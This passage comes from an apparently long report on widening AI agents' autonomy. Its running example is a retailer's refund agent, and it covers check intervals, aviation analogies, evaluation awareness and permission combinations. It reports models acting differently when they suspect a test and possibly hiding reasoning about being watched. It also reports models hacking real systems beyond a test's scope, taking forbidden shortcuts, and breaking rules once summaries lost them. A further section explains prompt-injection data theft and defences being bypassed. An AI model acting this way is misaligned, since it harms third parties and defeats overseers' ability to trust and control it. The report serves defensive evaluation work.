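For other businesses, Anthropic could examine only individual actions. In a sample of 998,481 actions, it found that 80% had some kind of safeguard and 73% appeared to have human involvement, though the model that classified them tended to report human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

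The 0.8% figure is less reassuring for long runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that a single prompt to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they occurred independently, a run of ten would have an 8% chance of including at least one, and a run of 100 would have a 55% chance. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the retailer should count its own.

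Anthropic infers from all this a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One of the two main supports for this inference is that METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But the five-hour figure measures how long the tasks take humans, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent could do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, in which case there would be no gap. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still says that together they suggest a gap.

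The other support is that turn length rose smoothly and staff got better results. If only ability limited how long agents ran, turns should have lengthened abruptly with each new model. They didn't, so some users were probably holding back. This is good evidence about users' habits, but users may hold back because more autonomy would be unsafe. Turns could also have lengthened because people had stopped looking closely. The study did not measure harm that users missed, and it gives no absolute success rate for the staff's hardest tasks, so success could have doubled from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

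The success it recorded came with people available to help. In the later Anthropic study, 4% of novices' troubled sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. The agent's ability to recover therefore seems to come partly from the person steering it, who would be absent from a longer unsupervised run.

Researchers could test the overhang directly by taking a random sample of turns that users interrupted, rerunning them without the interruption in a sealed copy of the system, and counting the harmful actions that follow. If there are few, most of the interruptions were unnecessary and the agent could have run longer.

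### Evidence for a longer interval

The retailer's own logs are better evidence than anyone's usage figures, if the retailer sorts failures by when they happened. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) borrows a method from medical statistics. It records the step at which an event first occurs in each run, and treats runs that end without the event as incomplete observations instead of successes. Applied to 400 invented runs of the supplier-account agent, with time measured in clock hours, the method gives these results:

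| Hour of the run | Runs still going at the start | First errors in that hour | Error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |

The agent made no errors in the fourth hour, but the evidence for that hour is the weakest because most runs had finished by then. The remaining runs also tend to involve the largest accounts, so a rising error rate could come from harder work as well as from longer work. To learn about hours five to eight, the retailer has to let some runs go that long while the bookkeeper still checks every four hours. The bookkeeper can review the work without correcting the agent, provided no payment leaves the company until the run ends.

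Drift, a gradual departure from the original task or its rules, needs a separate test because each step may look reasonable. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. An agent that made such a choice in its first hour could spend the next seven hours working carefully towards the wrong goal. The tester can ask the same 59 questions near the start and near the end of long runs, including some that depend on a rule stated only at the beginning, and compare the answers. If all 59 late answers are right, the upper bound on the late error rate is about 5%. The refund agent is less likely to drift if its software starts a new session for each complaint, because nothing carries over between complaints.

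The retailer also has to measure how quickly the supervisor detects errors. Her colleagues can plant 59 errors in the log at random times, as she did to test the clerks, and record when she notices each one. They should report the slowest detection times as well as the average. If she finds all 59 within a working day, she should find at least 95% of similar errors that quickly. The measured time should include the time taken to stop the agent, because it can keep making errors if she spots a fault on Friday evening and can't reach anyone with the authority to switch it off.

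The other limits determine how much damage the agent can do between checks. At 200 refunds a day of up to $50, it can pay out $1,250 an hour, which is $5,000 between checks made every four hours and $50,000 between weekly ones. If the supervisor catches nine faults in ten at each weekly check, one in ten will continue into a second week and could cost $100,000.

The interval also has to be shorter than the time available for undoing a mistake. Most refunds are held for 24 hours, so a daily check comes in time to stop a mistaken one. With weekly checks, most refunds will go out before anyone looks, and actions the manager approved as reversible can no longer be undone.

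Finally, the retailer should stop the agent at random moments and check the state it leaves behind. A stop between confirming a return and paying the customer might leave a refund that appears complete but was never sent. Twenty stops would have about a 99% chance of exposing a fault that occurs in one stop in five, but only about an 18% chance of exposing one that occurs in one stop in 100.

### Twin-engine aircraft

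Aviation regulators have been lengthening a similar interval since the 1980s. From 1953, US rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed. If one engine fails over the ocean, the passengers depend on the other for up to that long. As jet engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced extended-range rules, known as ETOPS, which allowed 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988 and more than 180 in 2007.

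The permitted time depends on how often engines shut down in flight. Section 21.4 of the US aviation regulations sets the rate that the manufacturer must help maintain across the world fleet, and section 121.374 sets the rate at which an airline must investigate its own engines. Both rates are averages over the previous 12 months. The thresholds below omit a 207-minute exception for the North Pacific.

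| Permitted time from an airport | World fleet: shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Airline: rate that triggers an investigation | Chance that the other engine fails on a full-length diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once airlines have made the required fixes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 17,000 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 25,000, for 240 minutes |

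The last column multiplies the fleet rate (0.05 in the top row) by the length of the diversion, assuming the engines fail independently. The permitted time doubled from 120 to 240 minutes, but the required rate fell by a factor of five, so the risk during a diversion fell.

Regulators count engine shutdowns because crashes after a double engine failure are far too rare to measure. The retailer can likewise count the faults its checks catch instead of waiting for large losses. The standard path to approval requires 250,000 engine hours of service from the same combination of aircraft and engine. At the rate permitted for 180-minute flights, that many hours would produce five shutdowns. The upper bound on the true rate would then be 0.042 per 1,000 hours, twice the permitted rate, so the count alone does not prove that the engines meet the limit. The FAA also relies on engineering analysis,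 continued monitoring and experience at the shorter interval. In its 1988 guidance, it expected an airline to fly 120-minute routes for about a year before asking for 180.

Other ETOPS rules address problems similar to those an agent's owner faces. Fire suppression in the cargo hold must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, much as a hold on an agent's refunds must last longer than the gap between human checks. The rules restrict an airline from having one technician service both engines on the same visit, because one mistake could then disable both. The aircraft also needs an open airport within reach, just as an agent needs a working off-switch.

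The Boeing 777 is an important exception to this precedent. It already had 180-minute approval when it entered service in 1995, based on its design and an extensive test programme. This approach suits engines better than agents, because engineers understand the stresses on an engine well and can reproduce them on a test rig, while a test of an agent may leave out the complaint that misleads it.

By the same arithmetic, the retailer's expected loss from undetected faults is roughly proportional to how often faults begin multiplied by the interval between checks. If the interval doubles, faults must begin half as often to keep the loss the same. If the retailer tolerates one new fault every 500 working hours with checks every four hours, showing that the rate is no higher takes about 1,500 fault-free hours, or nearly nine months. Justifying a daily check would take 3,000 hours, and a weekly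 check 15,000, which is more than seven years. The retailer can shorten that wait by reducing what a fault can cost per hour, for example with an automatic halt like the larger shop's.

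## Moving the agent into a new environment

The retailer also wants the agent to serve its Canadian shop. The agent would do the same kinds of work, at the same volume and with the same checks, but its American record may not predict how well it would perform there.

The agent will face complaints in French and different consumer law, and its tools may also behave differently. The Canadian database might store prices in Canadian dollars, in a field the agent has always read as US dollars. The people the agent deals with will also behave differently. If the Canadian warehouse scans returns once a week instead of daily, an agent that treats a missing scan as a missing parcel will refuse refunds to honest customers. The Canadian shop may also attract fraudsters who never tried the American one.

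Zhao and colleagues' conservative method gives a rough idea of how much testing the American record can save. If the tolerable harm is still 1 wrong refund in 100, a manager who is 90% confident that the Canadian error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 needs only 76 clean drafts. A manager who is 50% confident needs 296, about the same as the 299 required with no prior belief. The American record therefore saves much work only if the manager has strong reasons to think the two shops are alike.

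### From a test system to the open web

Software agents usually move through four environments.

| Environment | What the agent works with | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test system | Invented customers and orders | Mistakes that harm nobody, if the isolation works |
| Copy of live data | Real complaints, with their misspellings, gaps and duplicate accounts | Leaks of private data; exposure to instructions that fraudsters planted in old complaints |
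| Live internal systems | Current orders, payments and stock | Lost money, and errors that colleagues and other software act on |
| Open web | Pages and services that the retailer doesn't control | Attacks by any stranger who can edit a page; disclosures that nobody can take back |

Nothing in the copy of live data should reach a customer, but it contains customers' real email addresses, so a test system with a working mail server could email thousands of them. The retailer should replace the addresses before the agent sees the data.

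The Canadian shop is a second live internal system, so the agent would stay at the same point in the sequence. It should still start again with a copy of Canadian data, because its earlier stages all used American data. Checking parcels on couriers' websites would take the agent onto the open web. Approving only three couriers' sites would expand its access much less than approving the whole web. A driverless car's permit can be limited in a similar way, to particular roads, speeds and weather. Even read-only access carries some risk, because every page request sends information to whoever runs the site.

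### How much performance falls

The cleanest measurement comes from a 2025 benchmark of map questions, reviewed by Angelidis and colleagues, in which 11 agents either received the information they needed or had to fetch it through online map services. All 11 did worse when they had to fetch it, by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The questions were the same, so the fetching must have caused the drop. In a related study, 79.4% of the failures analysed came from faulty data or mismatched search results, and none came from bad planning. The refund agent could have the same trouble if clerks have always pasted the courier's record into the complaint and the agent must now look it up.

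Performance also varies with the type of data. On a disaster-mapping benchmark, the top-ranked agent scored 59.2% on tasks that used only ordinary optical images, 34.1% on tasks that needed radar images, 27.9% on those that needed map layers of points and outlines, and 17.3% on those that combined multi-wavelength images with height and slope data. These were different tasks, so some may simply have been harder. Seven of the 13 models got exactly the same score in the worst category, which suggests a common obstacle in the tasks or the scoring.

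The software around the model is part of the environment too. On the map questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from about 25% to 45% across five sets of software and tools. Newer models' performance may drop less in each of these comparisons, but a retailer that changes its agent software should still treat the change as a move to a new environment.

Smaller changes do much less damage. Most models coped well with the altered formats that Rabanser and colleagues tried, though these cover only part of what agents meet in practice. The robustness score compares each agent's accuracy after the changes with its accuracy before, so an agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks both times gets a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating such tests over time, because companies migrate databases and change data formats even when the agent isn't moved.

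### Evidence for the Canadian shop

The most direct evidence is a random sample of Canadian complaints. Suppose the Canadian shop receives 40 complaints a day and a fifth are in French. The clerks could check 299 drafts in eight working days, but only about 60 would be in French. If all 60 were correct, the upper bound on the French error rate would be 4.9%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 correct French drafts, or 38 working days. Until then, the retailer could let the agent handle the English complaints and leave the French ones to clerks.

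A company with shops in many countries can also test whether the agent copes with unfamiliar places by building and adjusting it on data from some shops and testing it on the rest. Angelidis and colleagues want mapping agents tested in a similar way, on disasters kept out of development and not just on new images of familiar ones. The sample size here is the number of unseen shops. If the agent does well in three of three, the upper bound on the share of similar shops where it would do badly is 63%, however many refunds it handled in each. With ten shops the bound falls to 26%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. Few companies have that many, so this kind of test is better at finding faults than at proving that an agent's record will hold in new places.

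Shadow operation in Canada would expose problems such as the weekly warehouse scan, because the agent would read the Canadian systems as they are that day. Replaying old complaints is less reliable, mainly because the replay system differs from the live one. Without those differences, Williams and colleagues' largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A tester with limited time should therefore make the replay tools match the live ones before looking for more recent complaints.

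Outsiders should carry out the attack testing, because developers tend to try attacks they have already thought of blocking. The usual upper bound doesn't apply to the results, because it is valid only if future cases resemble past ones, and a fraudster looks for the case the tests missed. The testers should instead report how many people tried, for how long, what they knew and what they would have earned by succeeding. They also have to attack the agent in its new environment, because resistance in one setting may not carry over to another, as with Claude Opus 4.6.

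Finally, the agent must recognise cases outside its approved setting, such as an order from the Mexican shop that arrives in the Canadian queue. Angelidis and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 solved more of the solvable tasks than any other model but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. If 2% of the refund agent's 200 daily complaints fell outside its approved setting and it recognised only 17% of them, it would decide about three complaints a day that it was not approved to handle.

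Ordinary software can check the country and currency before the agent sees a complaint, so the agent only has to recognise subtler cases, such as a product covered by a special Canadian rule. Testers can mix 59 of these cases into the shadow queue. If the agent sends all 59 to a clerk, it probably misses no more than about 5% of similar cases.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, also weakens the evidence from test systems, because the model may then behave differently from how it would in real use.

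The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

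Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 offline tests and the agent does nothing harmful. The upper bound on its rate of harm is then 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 40 clean runs give an upper bound of 7.2%. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the runs in which the model suspected a test are no evidence of how it behaves in the others. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise.

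Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the other test results up or down.

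Experiments have found effects in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other trap environments, but it did take them on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice describes the work as very tentative, after only a couple of days' research.

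*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

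The two findings may be compatible. The line given to Fable 5.2 mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which partly revealed the purpose of the test. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. The retailer can easily check its own agent by running the same cases with and without such a line. If the results differ, the offline error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in service.

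A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence either. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, in a test about falsifying records, its o3 model reasoned about how it was being graded or watched in 54.9% of runs late in training, but in only 2.7% by release. Its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded or watched.

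### What real use can repair

Models rarely write about being tested when they handle real requests. OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. Williams and colleagues found that replayed conversations, which begin with real users' messages, produced rates of evaluation awareness close to those in real use and far below those in conventional tests. Shadow operation should also keep evaluation awareness low, as long as the tools look and respond like the live ones.

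Auditing live work afterwards largely avoids the problem, because auditors can see what the agent did, whatever it believed about its situation. But an agent that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching could do worse once the retailer removes visible signs of supervision. OpenAI gives the example of a model that handles sensitive data and concludes that nobody is keeping logs. The auditors should therefore sample refunds made under the new arrangement, with the same instructions and visible logging the agent will have from then on.

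Real use can't replace deliberate tests of rare and dangerous situations, since the retailer can't wait for a major fraud to find out how the agent responds. Testers can send fraudulent test complaints through the ordinary web form, with any refunds going to cards the retailer owns. The agent receives them among real complaints, with few signs that they are a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, simulated deployment and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, because each method misses something.

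Bad results from a test also deserve more weight than good ones. A model may behave well only because it recognised the test, but harmful behaviour shows that the model is capable of it and sometimes chooses it.

### The 2026 cyber-test incidents

In 2026, several models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking, as is standard in such tests.

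Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blamed both the company's operational security and the models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

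In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A belief that nothing was real therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count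 bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because the models recognised the test.

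### Checking the boundary

The safety of a test depends on the boundary around it, and even many harmless runs are weak evidence that the boundary works. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents spanning six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. But the review covered runs in which Anthropic thought Claude *could* have reached the internet, so the rate among runs that were actually connected may be much higher. Also, if a thousand runs share one faulty configuration, they amount to a single test of the boundary.

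Looking back through the records is difficult too. The first review missed a set of connected runs that included the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it only shows with 95% confidence that the scan catches at least 47% of similar ones. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the scan.

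AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during the runs and reassessed its test design, and it was ready to resume most of its work. Later that month, AISI (2026) stated that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

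The retailer can apply the same principle to its copy of the shop.

- Before the first run, and after every change to the configuration, an engineer tries to reach a harmless outside address that the retailer owns, using each of the agent's tools. Every attempt should fail, and the logs at that address should show that nothing arrived.
- Someone who didn't build the environment repeats the check.
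- The copy contains no live passwords, real email addresses or working card numbers, so a single configuration error can't harm customers.
- Software records what each run could reach and stops the run if it makes any outside connection.

The agent's instructions should not describe the system as a simulation unless these checks have passed, and even then the description isn't a safeguard.

Live systems need the same check. Before the Canadian launch, an engineer should log in with the agent's credentials and try to open the Mexican shop's database. If it opens, the agent already has access to an environment that nobody has approved it to use.

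## When loosening one limit changes the risk of another

The retailer has so far considered each request with the other three limits held fixed. But it wants several changes within a year, and the evidence for one change may no longer apply once another is made.

### How harm builds up between checks

A rough estimate of how much harm an agent can do before anybody looks is:

harmful actions = copies × actions per hour × hours between checks × chance that an action is harmful

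If one copy of an agent performs 60 actions an hour, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm, and is checked hourly, the expected number of harmful actions between checks is 1 × 60 × 1 × 0.00001 = 0.0006. With ten copies and a check every eight hours, it is 10 × 60 × 8 × 0.00001 = 0.048, or 80 times as many. The agent's error rate is the same in both cases, so a report that gave only that rate would not show the increase.

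The factor of 80 applies to harm that piles up between two checks. Over a whole eight-hour day the total rises only tenfold, because checking less often doesn't make isolated mistakes more common. Faults that continue until somebody stops them are worse. Suppose a fault begins once every 10,000 hours on average, affects every copy and makes all their later actions harmful. The expected number of harmful actions between checks is then roughly:

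copies × actions per hour × (hours between checks)² / (2 × 10,000)

This gives 0.003 for one copy with hourly checks and 1.92 for ten copies with eight-hour checks, a 640-fold increase. The interval enters the calculation twice because a fault is more likely to start during a longer interval and also has longer to run before the next check.

Neither formula includes the size of each harm. Scope and environment affect both how large a harm is and how likely it is. If the higher refund ceiling makes the average loss four times as large and the Canadian shop triples the error rate, the 80-fold increase becomes a 960-fold increase in money lost.

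The formulas also assume that every check catches everything and that the chance of harm stays the same when other limits change. That chance often does change, because more refunds attract more fraud and longer runs give an agent more time to drift. Even having a working tool may change how a model behaves. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of this in which a model gets the same prompts and the same rules about transferring money in two conditions, but has working tools in only one.

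### Three permissions that allow theft

Some harms are possible only when an agent has several permissions at once, so multiplying the small risks of each permission won't predict them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known case. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send information out. An instruction planted in that text can then make the agent send the private data to an attacker. The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and can't reliably distinguish which to follow.

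This theft requires the agent to have access to private data, to a stranger's text that carries the planted instruction, and to an outgoing channel through which the data can leave. Of the eight ways to turn these three permissions on or off, only the one with all three on allows the theft, so testing each permission alone and then every pair would miss it.

The refund agent already reads complaints and looks up customers' orders, so letting it send emails gives it all three permissions. A reviewer who checked only whether the emails were accurate would miss the problem. A single tool can also grant all three at once. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes.

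*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two capabilities can each be safe alone but make a forbidden outcome possible when one agent has both. An owner can therefore list the smallest forbidden combinations once, then check whether each request, added to what the agent can already do, would complete one of them. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on a checking method based on this framework, and acknowledges that the underlying logic is old.

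Risky combinations are common enough to justify checking for them. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 add-ons for agents from one public registry. Of these, 651 passed inspection individually, which makes 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scan flagged 22% of the pairs for combining capabilities such as reading files and sending data out. Human review of a sample upheld only about 18% of the flagged combinations, which suggests that roughly 4% of all pairs carry a real risk that inspecting add-ons one at a time would miss.

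When permissions allowed a dangerous combination, whether the model acted on it depended on the model's own tendencies. When testers directly asked for one harmful sequence, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out at least part of it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

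- A: it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does. Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that a spam message tries to hijack. The owner can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it without real private data. The owner can remove C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

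In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because C covers changing things, which his own three-part version had left out, as well as sending data. He later added a criticism to the same piece: Meta's diagram marks A and C together as safe, but the pair can do harm without any private data. For example, a false complaint could persuade the refund agent to pay. The rule also treats each property as present or absent, so a capped refund to the original card counts the same as an unrestricted bank transfer. It is a good way to spot a dangerous combination, but satisfying it doesn't make an agent safe. Meta itself warns that the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

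Timing complicates the rule further because an agent still remembers what it has read after it loses a permission. If it reads customer records, loses access to them and then gains access to the open web, it holds only two properties at that moment but can still leak the records. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* therefore proposes counting every property the agent has held since its session began. Helper agents inherit the count, which resets only when the software clears the agent's entire memory. This would also forbid a sequence that Meta allows, in which an agent browses the web and then permanently loses outside communication before opening private systems. That sequence is safe if outside communication stays off, so the stricter rule is simpler to check but prevents some useful work.

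Later evidence weakens the case for human approval, the rule's fallback. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so approval gave less protection as requests accumulated. Testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, but a retailer would be unwise to assume, without measuring, that its clerks do much better.

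An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate evaluation of planted instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models using that check. The attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so they are closer to 72 independent cases, which give an upper bound of about 4% on the attack success rate. That bound applies only to similar attacks. Within weeks, Willison (2026) reported that a researcher had found a way past the check, and agreed that unattended agents should run in isolation with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

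Tests with fixed attacks have made defences look stronger than they were. Willison summarises a 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original reports, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero.

Blocking the outgoing channel is usually the easiest fix. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests but doesn't try to keep planted instructions out. The block still needs testing. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, but researchers showed that an attacker could still extract files because one of those domains accepted uploads to the attacker's own account. For the refund agent, ordinary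 software can write the email from a fixed template and send it to the address on the order, so that the agent supplies only the refund amount.

### Long runs and powerful tools

The theft example depends on an attacker, but *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar jump in risk during ordinary work. When a long run produces more text than a model can take in, the agent's software usually replaces earlier steps with a summary. The summary may describe the task well but leave out a rule, such as a ban on deleting messages.

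The experiment independently varied three things: whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether the summary left out the rules, and whether the agent had a tool that could be used to break them. It tested five models on all eight combinations in six simulated settings, for a total of 1,200 runs. The agent always had an authorised way to finish the job. A run counted as a failure only if the agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect.

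Neither losing the rules nor having the dangerous tool did much harm by itself, but agents failed in 55% of runs when the two were combined. In ten further settings, they failed in 62% of runs, but when Ying and colleagues restored the rules and left the tool in place, there were no failures in 250 runs. Summaries led to failures only when they omitted the rules, in which case agents failed in 87% of runs.

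The retailer could easily create this combination through two reasonable requests. It might test long runs with harmless tools, then test a powerful new tool in short runs, and see no failures in either test. Ying and colleagues' 55% shows how much can depend on whether a summary keeps the rules, which neither test would examine. They removed the rules deliberately, so the figure doesn't measure how often real summaries lose them. The problem is easy to fix, because the software can add the full rules again after every summary, and a technical block can prevent actions the agent must never take.

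### One change at a time or several

Box's *Do Interactions Matter?* (1989) describes an experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF, where engineers tested three design features at two settings each, in all eight combinations. Changing the shape of the outer ring and the heat treatment together made bearings last five times as long. Box thinks engineers had missed this for decades because most of them changed only one feature at a time. Testing one change at a time can also miss a harmful combination.

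An agent's four limits, each at its old or proposed setting, can be combined in 16 ways. Each combination needs 299 clean runs to bound its failure rate at 1%. In the table below, a run is one interval between checks.

| Strategy | Combinations tested | Clean runs needed | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit at a time | 5: the old settings and four single changes | 1,495 | Harm that needs two or more changes |
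| Single and paired changes | 11: the five above and six pairs | 3,289 | Harm that needs three or more changes |
| All combinations | 16 | 4,784 | Rare harm, and harm that appears only at other settings |

Testing changes in pairs catches many of the failures that testing them one at a time misses. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures its researchers studied, and that progressively fewer failures needed three to six. That work covered conventional software, so the proportions may differ for agents. Testing pairs would expose the failures that Ying and colleagues found, but not a theft that needs three permissions. A single limit can also contain several permissions, so even testing all 16 combinations of the four limits doesn't replace a list of forbidden permission combinations.

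Testing all the limits together also uses runs more efficiently. If the retailer makes 94 runs of each of the 16 combinations, or 1,504 in all, each limit is at its old setting in 752 runs and at its new one in the other 752. Testing one limit at a time takes about as many runs but compares only 299 at the old setting with 299 at the new one. However, 94 clean runs of any one combination give an upper bound of 3.1%, so the retailer still needs more runs of the combination it intends to use. Long intervals between checks also take a long time to test. If the new setting is weekly checks, 752 runs of 40 hours would keep 20 copies of the shop's systems busy day and night for nine weeks.

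If the retailer already knows which settings it wants, it can test them together first. A clean result for that full combination is the most relevant evidence it can get. It needs to test other combinations mainly to find the cause of a failure.

In live use, a manager who changes one limit at a time can tell which change caused a problem and reverse it. Writing from a software engineer's point of view in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises teams to "Move up one axis at a time." The first axis is how far one agent may go from its user, and the second is how many agents run and who coordinates them. Longer runs bring drift and forgotten instructions, while parallel work brings conflicting edits and duplicated decisions, so the two need different safeguards. The advice is practical but not backed by measurements. The first axis also combines scope with time unsupervised, which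 Ying and colleagues' results suggest keeping separate.

A manager who loosens one limit at a time can misjudge the risk by treating old approvals as permanent. If the agent was given wider scope because it performed well while a supervisor checked every four hours, that record doesn't show that the wider scope is safe with weekly checks. The manager can also misjudge the risk by comparing each step only with the one before. Doubling four of the quantities in the accumulation formula, one after another, may look modest each time, but together the changes make the expected harm 16 times as high. The retailer should therefore test the changes together in a copy of the shop, introduce them one at a time in live use, and at each step compare the total risk with the risk under the original settings.

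### Paying for one change with another

An owner can also tighten one limit so that another can be loosened. Several of Meta's examples work this way. A travel assistant may read the web and use a customer's personal details because a person confirms each booking. A coding agent may change live systems without constant approval because filters keep out text from untrusted authors. Regulators can make similar trades. California's early permits let Cruise run driverless taxis but restricted where and when they could operate.

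The accumulation formula helps to work out how far to tighten one limit when loosening another. Weekly checks would let the refund agent pay out $50,000 between checks instead of $5,000. The retailer could bring that back to $5,000 by cutting the agent's volume from 200 refunds a day to 20, or by cutting the ceiling from $50 to $5. But with the lower ceiling, a fault could still affect 1,000 customers before the next check, compared with 100 under the lower volume. Offsetting one limit with another usually holds one measure of harm steady while another gets worse, so whoever requests the change should report both.

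Tightening one limit to make up for loosening another is less useful when a single action can do all the damage. Cutting the number of times an agent opens the customer database makes a leak less likely, but doesn't reduce how much data a leak could expose. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents often turned to more powerful tools when ordinary ones failed, so removing an ordinary tool to compensate for a longer run might even raise the risk. The retailer has to test the new combination of limits as a whole.

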